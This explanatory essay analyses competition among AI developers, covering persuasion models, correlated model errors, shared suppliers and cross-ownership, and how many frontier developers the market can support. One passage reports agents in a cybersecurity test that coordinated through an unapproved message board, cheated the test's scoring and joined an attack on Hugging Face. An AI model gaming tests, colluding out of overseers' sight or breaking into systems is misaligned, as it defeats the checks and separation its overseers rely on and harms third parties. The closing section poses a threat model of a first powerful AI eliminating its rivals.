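Two opposed advisers were enough in the doctor's case partly because both knew which drug each patient needed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in persuasion* gives an example where each of two drug companies can reveal only how good its own drug is for each consumer. Each drug has a one-in-five chance of being good for a given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be good. The table gives the share of all consumers who buy from each company.

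| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals its drug's quality |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% for company 1, 20% for company 2 |
| Company 1 reveals its drug's quality | 20% for company 1, 40% for company 2 | 34% and 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies merged, they would reveal everything, because total sales would rise from 50% of consumers to 68%.

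The result changes if either company can commission independent trials of both drugs. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competitors never reveal strictly less than they would if they colluded, provided that each can add to what the others have revealed and reach any more informative result on its own. The proof doesn't cover companies that choose at random what to reveal. Wu and Ye found in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, that two competing senders revealed more in total than one.

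When each sender can inform people only about its own proposal, the number of senders may matter a great deal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that senders who compete to be chosen reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

AI developers could be in either position. Their models learn from much of the same public material, but a drug company's model might also have access to unpublished trials. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the original model to advisers with different information. Its theorems guarantee the user only what she could have learned from an adviser that shared her aims and had only the information common to all the relevant advisers. If each company kept its trials secret, the guarantee would cover only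 what the doctor could have learned from public studies.

### One model for many users

The 2026 paper is mainly about users who disagree with one another. It compares developers that can adapt a model to each user with developers that must offer everyone the same model. When developers can adapt the model, competition protects each user separately, under a condition much like market alignment, because a developer can win over a badly served user by offering her a better rule without changing what it tells anyone else.

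If each developer must offer every user the same model, the users may all end up uninformed. Suppose two investors are choosing between the same shares, and each will stay out of the market without good information. Developer 1 gains 0.25 if investor 1 picks the right share and 0.75 if investor 2 stays out, while developer 2's interests are the reverse. A model that informs one investor also informs the other, so each developer prefers to reveal nothing and gain 0.75. If the developers could adapt their models to each investor, each would inform the one it wanted to help, so both investors would choose well and each developer would gain only 0.25.

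New users can cause similar trouble when users share a model, because a developer that wants to keep a newcomer uninformed may start withholding information from everyone. If developers adapt their models to each user, existing users keep their guarantees whatever the newcomer wants.

Shared models can still serve everyone under a stronger condition, that each developer's aims are a weighted mix of the users' aims. If a developer can also offer one rule that is best for all users, for example by revealing everything it knows, a user's loss is at most 2ε divided by the largest weight that any developer gives her. This bound gives almost no protection to a group that every developer gives little weight.

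Collina and colleagues estimated these weights from opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as developers. With people grouped by political ideology and only one model, the multiplier on the error (one divided by the weight) for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models cut the multiplier by orders of magnitude, while religious groups needed four or five models before it settled. Even a multiplier of 7 is large, since with an ε of 0.05 it would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models only answered survey questions, so the test measured how varied their views were, not how they would behave when competing to influence people.

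## When do several AI systems count as one competitor?

Averaging many advisers' answers removes random errors only if the advisers don't all make the same errors. Similarly, several sellers may do little for buyers if they all rely on one supplier or have the same owner. Counting products can miss both problems. A law firm comparing five AI legal assistants, for example, may not know that all five send its questions to the same underlying model.

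The effective number of competitors is the number of equal, fully independent rivals that would produce the same degree of competition as the actual ones. One formula uses market shares, and another uses how closely the systems' errors match. The two formulas can give very different numbers for the same market.

### Counting by market share

The first formula is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and 1/0.38 is about 2.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equal firms. Competition authorities use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, when they review mergers.

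Cournot's model gives a reason for squaring the shares. In the running example of an AI service, each seller's margin in dollars equals its number of customers, so bigger sellers have bigger margins. Suppose three sellers have costs of $10, $22 and $28 a month per customer. The price settles at $40, and they serve 30, 18 and 12 customers, or 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. Their average margin is $22.80 per customer, which equals 60 customers divided by 2.63. Three equal sellers with costs of $20 would each have a margin of $20.

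But three equal sellers would also charge $40, so customers pay the same in both markets. The average margin is higher in the uneven market only because the seller with the lowest costs serves half the customers. A low effective number can simply mean that one seller is more efficient than the rest.

Market shares are also a poor measure of what a buyer could gain by threatening to leave. A market split 90% to 10% has an effective number of 1.2. If the smaller developer has an equally good model and spare computing power, a customer can bargain almost as well as in an evenly split market, but the threat to switch isn't credible if that developer's model is much worse. And the formula treats every firm as independent, so it doesn't account for collusion or a common owner.

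### Counting by correlation

The second formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. If the errors of n systems have an average correlation of r, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A group of n systems counts as n competitors if the correlation between their errors is 0, and as one if the correlation is 1, because the systems then err together. Ten systems with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

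*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. If each of n systems has an error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average error is the sum of n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, divided by n². This equals v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average error of N independent systems has variance v/N, so the two variances are equal when N = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). As n grows, N approaches 1/r but stays below it, so at a correlation of 0.5, averaging a million systems reduces the variance less than averaging two independent ones.

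This formula suits advice, where the point of asking again is to catch mistakes, but it can mislead when applied to prices. Two AI models that always give the same answers count as one adviser, because the second adds no useful opinion. But they are also perfect substitutes, and in Bertrand's model of price competition, two such sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost, as long as they don't collude.

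Even for advice, the formula leaves out errors that never vary. Suppose ten advisers all overrate a drug by the same amount for every patient, and their other errors are unrelated. The correlation is zero, so the formula counts ten advisers, but averaging their answers does not reduce the bias. When errors tend to offset each other, the formula counts more advisers than there are, so two advisers with a correlation of −0.5 count as four.

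### How often do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On a second set of questions with more options, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent respondents would agree more often than chance, but probably not this often.

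After allowing for other differences, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who compared the two models' answers would almost never have caught an error that both made.

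Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a model drawn at random from a pool, about 20% got none, roughly as many as if five or six employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap.

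Several studies from 2026 let us calculate the effective number. The largest, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software.

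| Study | Task | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Comparing two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | Classifying software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

In Kohli's sentence task, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 94%, and shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The first five models were equivalent to almost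 two independent votes, and at this correlation, adding more models could never raise that number above 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The three most similar pairs all paired models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number fell slightly, to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

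People also share mistakes, though fewer than AI systems do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people answering the same kinds of questions were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This is a rougher comparison with AI systems, because the human figure comes from different questions and because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

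Most of these models are at least a generation old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found has continued, their remaining mistakes may be more alike. The similarity probably comes from what the models have in common. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model's error as a combination of a factor shared by all the models and noise specific to that model, and names similar training data and designs as sources of correlation. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, could strengthen the shared factor.

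### One model behind several products

Copies of one model are the clearest example of AI systems that are not independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model typically carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings. For the most self-consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

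Dependence is harder to notice when different companies put their names on products that use the same model. In the running example, suppose one developer supplies five companies that sell competing assistants. The developer spends $20 a month per customer to run the model and charges the companies $60. Even if the five compete as hard as Bertrand's model allows, undercutting each other until none has any margin left, customers still pay $60, the monopoly price.

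A second developer could change this without any new assistant entering the market. If it offered the five companies an equally good model for $50, one of them would switch and undercut the others. So when sellers build products on other firms' models, the number of models they can switch between matters more than the number of sellers. Large resellers may also bargain better than their customers could.

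Microsoft resells OpenAI's models and may also be a rival to OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) said in February that its licence to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products was exclusive and unchanged. The two companies renegotiated their contract in April, which loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's cloud business. A customer who chooses a Microsoft assistant over ChatGPT may still get much the same technology at a different price.

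### Shared chips and clouds

Developers with entirely different models can still depend on the same suppliers. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Amazon and Google also sell their own AI models.

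These suppliers also sell Anthropic's models. According to Lichtenberg, the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% from January to September 2026. Anthropic warned investors that these arrangements let the cloud companies see its prices and terms on their platforms. Google can therefore see at least some of the terms on which Claude competes with its own Gemini. This matters because collusion is easier when sellers can see each other's discounts.

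A supplier could also favour itself when computing power is scarce. Anthropic's prospectus mentions the risk that cloud companies will put their own needs first, or those of other developers they have invested in. In a shortage, a customer unhappy with Google's model might then find that Anthropic couldn't take on more work, which would reduce the effective number of competitors.

But long contracts may also help buyers. Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the computing power, so if demand fell short, it would have good reason to cut prices to fill the spare capacity.

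A supplier can profit from a rival's success. Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI between July and September 2026, about 11% of its total (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). If Microsoft took a customer from OpenAI, it would gain a sale but might lose some of this income.

### Who owns whom

Several companies own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6%. By August, Amazon had finished paying $50 billion for about 5% of OpenAI, according to 张's article *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

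Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library. The technology writer Siegler put the stake at about 23% in March 2026, after OpenAI had raised more money. Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, agreed to invest $30 billion in that round, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). It later committed $10 billion to Anthropic, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). That was part of a $26 billion share sale whose other buyers included Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and holds about 13% of it, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SoftBank's November results.

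| Owner | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | What else it sells to or against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | About 5% | Cloud computing, chips, Nova models |
| Google | 13.4% | None, on Siegler's March estimate | Cloud computing, chips, Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Part of the $26 billion sale | About 23%, on Siegler's March estimate | Cloud computing, AI assistants |
| Nvidia | $10 billion committed in November | $30 billion agreed in February | Chips |
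| SoftBank | None, on Siegler's March estimate | About 13% | – |

The cloud and chip companies can't simply order Anthropic to raise its prices. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners hold a class of shares that carries no votes. A company belonging to the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

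But a stake without votes can change how its owner behaves. If Google raises the price of Gemini and some customers leave for Claude, Google gets back part of the lost profit through its shares in Anthropic. If only two developers sold the AI service in the running example, and one owned 13.4% of the other, then in Cournot's model the owner would sell a little less and the price would rise from $46.67 to $47.91. This is the price that 1.87 independent sellers would produce, so the stake raises the price as much as losing 0.13 of a competitor would. Google also earns money from Claude through supply contracts and resale fees, which would add to the effect.

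This calculation assumes that Google's managers take the stake into account when they price Gemini. Economists disagree about whether firms do this under common ownership, where the same investors own shares in several rivals. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, studied US airlines, whose largest shareholders were often the same investment funds. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They traced the correlation between common ownership and fares to the airlines' market shares, which form part of the usual measure of common ownership, and found no effect from the ownership itself. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals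 and found that prices were more consistent with each firm maximising its own profit than with firms also considering their shareholders' stakes in rivals.

The airline dispute is largely about whether a fund's interests influence the people who set fares. That question is easier to answer for Google, which owns its Anthropic shares directly. Amazon's interests are more mixed. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce the value of its stakes in both, but cheaper models might also bring more business to its cloud. And without money from Amazon and Google, Anthropic might have been a weaker competitor to both.

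### Separate agents that worked together

AI systems that start out separate may come to act together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated in August with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the test, then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

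Companies may rely on keeping AI agents separate as a safeguard. One agent might keep a firm's books while another, isolated from the first, checks them. If the two find a way to communicate, the firm could lose its check without noticing. This could happen even if earlier tests had shown that the agents' errors were unrelated, because tests of agents working alone can't predict what they will do once they can coordinate.

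About 500 of the 1,200 agents apparently stayed out of the attack, so the group didn't act as a single agent. All the agents were OpenAI's, and agents from competing developers might have had less in common or less reason to help one another.

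## How many frontier AI developers can the market support?

Independent developers protect customers only while they stay in business, and they must spend a great deal to build a leading AI model before the first customer pays. The number of rivals therefore depends partly on how many can earn that money back. That depends on how hard they compete, because sellers with no margin can't recover what they spent.

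### Why seven sellers need four times the market of three

In the running example, with 100 potential customers, each of n Cournot sellers makes a margin of 80/(n + 1) dollars on each of its 80/(n + 1) customers, so it earns 6,400/(n + 1)² dollars a month. If the market is S times as large, each seller earns S times as much.

Suppose each seller must also spend F dollars a month on developing its model, however many customers it has. Under free entry, any firm that expects to cover F can join, so firms keep arriving until one more would lose money. Leaving fractions aside, they stop when

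6,400 × S/(n + 1)² = F, or equivalently n + 1 = 80 × √(S/F).

The table shows the result when F is $400.

| Potential customers | Sellers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | $40 |
| 400 | 7 | $30 |
| 1,600 | 15 | $25 |
| 2,500 | 19 | $24 |

Going from three sellers to seven doubles n + 1 from 4 to 8, which requires a market four times as large. Much of that growth only makes up for competition lowering what sellers make per customer. With three sellers, each makes $20 per customer and covers $400 with 20 customers. With seven, each makes only $10 per customer and needs 40 customers to cover the same amount.

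If F rose to $1,600 and the number of potential customers stayed at 100, the market would support one seller instead of three. If the market grows as fast as F, the number of sellers doesn't change.

### Harder competition leaves room for fewer sellers

Sellers in Cournot's model compete fairly gently. With 400 potential customers and the same $400 of development costs, the number of sellers that can survive depends heavily on how they compete.

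| How the sellers behave | Sellers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| They all charge the monopoly price | 16 | $60 |
| They compete as in Cournot's model | 7 | $30 |
| They would compete as in Bertrand's model | 1 | $60 |

Sixteen colluding sellers charge the same price as a monopolist. In the Bertrand market, as in John Sutton's example, only one firm enters because two couldn't cover their costs. Bresnahan and Reiss call this a natural monopoly. Customers do best when competition is moderate, with margins low enough to benefit them but high enough to keep several sellers in business.

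In the "contestable market" theories that Bresnahan and Reiss mention, the threat of entry keeps prices down even when there are few actual rivals. If a newcomer could take over all 400 potential customers as soon as doing so became profitable, a lone seller could charge only about $21.27, just enough to cover its costs and well below the $30 that seven Cournot sellers would charge. But the threat works only if a newcomer can leave without losing much, and a developer can't get back what it spent on a failed model. Someone who already has a usable model and some spare chips is a more credible threat.

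### When a bigger market brings bigger budgets

Both calculations treat F as an amount set for the firm, like a licence fee. But AI developers choose how much to spend, and they spend more to build better models. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton called such costs endogenous sunk costs, meaning that competition determines their size. If spending wins customers, a larger market makes each improvement worth more, so firms raise their budgets. The extra revenue then pays for better products and leaves little room for new firms.

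In a simple version of the model, buyers spend a fixed total of S, and n equally good sellers compete as in Cournot's model. Each earns a profit of S/n² before development costs. Quality is measured by price, so an AI system that is 10% better sells for 10% more. A seller that improves its quality by 1% raises its profit before development costs by about 2(n − 1)²/n percent. The same improvement is assumed to raise its development costs by β percent.

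Each seller keeps improving its product until the extra profit just equals the extra cost. Free entry also makes total profit, before development costs, equal to total development cost. Since the totals are equal and the increases are equal, the percentages must be equal too:

2(n − 1)²/n = β.

S does not appear in this equation, so a market ten times as large supports the same number of sellers, each spending ten times as much. That number depends only on how much buyers will pay for what the extra spending achieves.

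| Rise in what buyers will pay when a seller doubles its development spending | Sellers the market supports |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 40% | 2 |

### Do AI developers fit Sutton's model?

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe a cost structure that fits either model. Developers pay a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller one to adapt it to each use, and comparatively little to run it. Spending on computing power for leading systems had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. They warned that the number of developers a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast", but the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

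Since then, the market has probably grown faster than training costs. *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimates that businesses' yearly spending on using generative AI rose about a hundredfold, from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $176.8 billion in September 2026. If training costs had tripled each year, they would have risen only about thirtyfold, and under the square-root rule a market that had supported three sellers would now support about six. But the share of this spending going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69% in the last year.

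The training runs themselves may not have become much more expensive. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That many calculations would cost about $140 million on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rent for $2 an hour. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. The largest Claude models may have cost more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to exceed 10²⁶.

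If $140 million were the whole cost of entry, a market of $176.8 billion could support about 35 developers in the fixed-spending model. But *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's findings, puts yearly spending on model development at an estimated $102.5 billion. Split evenly among five developers, that would give each enough for almost 150 training runs at $140 million. Much of the money presumably goes on experiments, abandoned runs, data and salaries. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithmic progress has recently contributed more to models' abilities.

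The cost of entering the frontier AI market looks more like the entry cost in Sutton's model than like a fixed licence fee. A newcomer could afford the final training run for a good model, but the research needed to work out what to run costs far more, and the amount depends on what its rivals spend.

#### Can the market pay for what developers spend?

Menlo estimates development spending at $102.5 billion and revenue at $176.8 billion, so sellers would need margins averaging 58% of revenue to cover that spending. In the fixed-spending model, n sellers together keep 1/n of what buyers spend. Five sellers would keep about $35 billion and two about $88 billion, neither of which would cover development spending.

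Developers spending this much must be counting on growth, weaker competition than the Cournot model assumes, or other income. Menlo's revenue figure covers only businesses, so consumer subscriptions make up part of the shortfall. If the market tripled and development spending stayed the same, five sellers could cover that spending.

Business spending on AI grew more than fivefold in the year to September, but it may be slowing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending rose only 1.65% in October among American businesses that use Ramp, a financial software company. At that rate, their spending would take more than five years to triple. A single month is weak evidence about the long run, but most of these businesses' AI spending comes from engineering teams, where growth has stalled.

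### Who is at the frontier in late 2026?

The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. A year later, in November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and the revision listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the top four developers. xAI's model reached the top three only 17 months after Musk founded the company.

Meta joined the leaders in October 2026. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes Muse Wonder as Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Counting SpaceXAI, which now makes xAI's Grok models, about five developers are at or near the frontier. SpaceXAI's place is debatable because the evidence for it here is mainly commercial.

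Sales are much more concentrated than that count suggests. The table shows Menlo's estimates of what businesses spend to use models through their own software, and the share of Ramp's business customers that pay each developer.

| Developer | Share of spending, 2025 | Share of spending, 2026 | Ramp customers paying it, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% | 40.6% |
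| Google | 21% | 9% | – |
| SpaceXAI | – | – | 6.3% |

The effective number of competitors, by the market-share formula, fell from about 3.5 to 2.5 in a year. Menlo's figures come from a survey of nearly 400 American decision makers and call for some caution because Menlo has a stake in Anthropic. But the market for coding tools shows a similar pattern. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies together hold 70% of that market.

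Customers are less tied to one seller than these shares suggest. About 57% of Ramp's customers pay for AI, so at least half of those must pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. A firm that has both can quickly move work from one to the other. SpaceXAI's share of customers also rose by 2.2 percentage points in one month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push prices down.

#### How far behind are the followers?

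Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. The research group Epoch AI found that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in ability was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

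Open models lag further behind on some tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer lag may be closer to what a customer with an unusual problem would notice.

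According to 岳's account of the Menlo report, Chinese developers receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open models. Kimi alone accounts for 61% of that spending and DeepSeek for 15%, while Meta's Llama accounts for 7%.

#### What has happened to prices?

Open models accounted for 19% of American businesses' AI use but 4% of their spending on models. Sellers charge by the token, a chunk of text roughly as long as a short word. A million tokens cost $0.13 on average from open models and $0.70 from closed ones, and the open price had fallen by about two-thirds in a year. Kharazian found that the average price across all models fell 21% in one month.

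Prices can fall without margins falling, because running a model also gets cheaper and customers may be switching to smaller models. Korinek and Vipra had better evidence of low margins in 2024, when many observers thought developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They compared the market to Bertrand's model of price competition. The most popular seller may now face less pressure to cut prices. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers use up the tokens they bought, which gives OpenAI a chance to offer more flexible terms.

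Patience argues that open models don't need to win customers to limit what everyone else charges. This fits the version of Bertrand's model in which the seller of a better product can charge its own cost plus the value of its lead. Customers currently pay more than five times as much for closed models that are only months ahead, although some of the difference reflects higher running costs. In Sutton's model, customers' willingness to pay this much for a small lead suggests that the market will have few sellers, unless even a small lead is very expensive to achieve.

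### What pushes towards fewer developers?

Computing power is the most obvious barrier to entry. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the capacity a newcomer needs to match the largest more than triples each year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and a shortage helps companies that already have chips. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so other companies had enough to support several more serious developers if they chose to.

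A leading developer could also extend its lead through customers' data, if its model learns from users, improves and attracts more of them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the point at which this loop turns an oligopoly into a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra doubt that the loop is the main danger for AI, because users' data is not the chief source of improvement. They also cite work by Joshua Gans showing that such a loop can favour firms that are behind, if each extra piece of data improves a model less than the one before.

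They take more seriously the possibility that a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next one sooner, pull further ahead and eventually dominate. There are now signs of the first step, AI speeding up AI research. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an assessment by METR. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress.

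So far, the loop doesn't seem to have favoured a single developer. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text before their later training. The error measure had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At least two developers are therefore speeding up at once. The danger to the others is greater, because if progress at the frontier doubles in speed, a follower that stays four months behind is twice as far behind in ability.

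The followers may also be further behind than public comparisons suggest, because those comparisons use released models and leave out any lead that a developer keeps for its own research. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time.

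### What lets new developers in?

Better methods help developers catch up by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer seven months behind could match the leader's old model with about a third of the computing power the leader used. CNAS, an American think tank, had expected the present pattern, in which rising costs leave an oligopoly at the frontier while older abilities spread quickly.

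Whether this helps newcomers depends on how fast the methods become known. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The results may differ for the leading developers, which use private methods and train much larger models. If data matters most for them too, a newcomer may gain more from getting a leader's training data than from hiring its engineers.

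Through distillation, followers can get some of that material from a stronger model's answers or worked solutions. They gain part of the leader's ability without paying for the research that produced it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says modern AI development relies heavily on distillation and model-generated training data, and warns that counts of training calculations often miss both.

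Distillation also reduces what the leader gains from its research. If rivals can copy most of an improvement within four months, the leader has only four months to profit from it. In Sutton's model, this is like a smaller reward for each doubling of the budget, so developers would spend less and the market would have room for more of them. But followers that rely on copying need a leader to copy. The leader can stop them by keeping its best models off the market, but then customers can't buy those models either.

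Some developers can also stay in the market without covering their costs. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either of its latest models, one of which it gives away. Google and Amazon can fund models from other businesses, and governments may support national developers for reasons unrelated to profit. The free-entry calculation doesn't limit such firms, although their owners may eventually stop funding the losses. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI in a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra link that deal and two similar ones to the realisation that rising costs left room for fewer developers.

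### A likely range of three to five

Three to five frontier developers seems the most reasonable estimate for the next few years. There are about five now, but two of them receive 86% of what businesses spend on using models through their own software, and current revenue doesn't cover five frontier development budgets. Two or three developers might support themselves mainly by selling AI, with one or two more funded by income from other businesses. Several open-weight developers would probably follow some months behind. The evidence for this estimate is weak, and both one and eight are possible.

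Slower revenue growth would be the first thing to reduce the number of frontier developers. If October's growth rate lasted, developers with no other business would have to cut their research or merge. If every developer cut research, the number might not change, since each would need less revenue to survive. A price war would be more damaging, because it would reduce margins before any developer had recovered what it spent.

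Automated research could leave room for only one frontier developer if the benefits stayed inside the leading company. Know-how seems valuable enough for developers to guard closely. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that knowledge leaked or spread through hiring, the leader's advantage would shrink.

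Specialisation would raise the number. If one developer made the best model for medicine and another the best for engineering, each could earn a margin in its own field. More developers could then survive, but they wouldn't all be competing for the same customers.

Safety rules could raise the number too. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models' abilities and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in Pachocki's proposal. While the leaders waited, followers could catch up, leaving more developers at the frontier. Low training costs make such a pause harder to enforce, because a developer that hadn't agreed to it might need too little computing power for anyone to notice.

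## Could the first powerful AI system eliminate its rivals?

In market models, a developer can go bankrupt or merge, but no rival can destroy it. This assumption may fail once AI systems can use force. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many powerful systems would survive if the first of them could attack the rest. They hope several would, because they think people would be safer that way, but their model often predicts that only one would survive.

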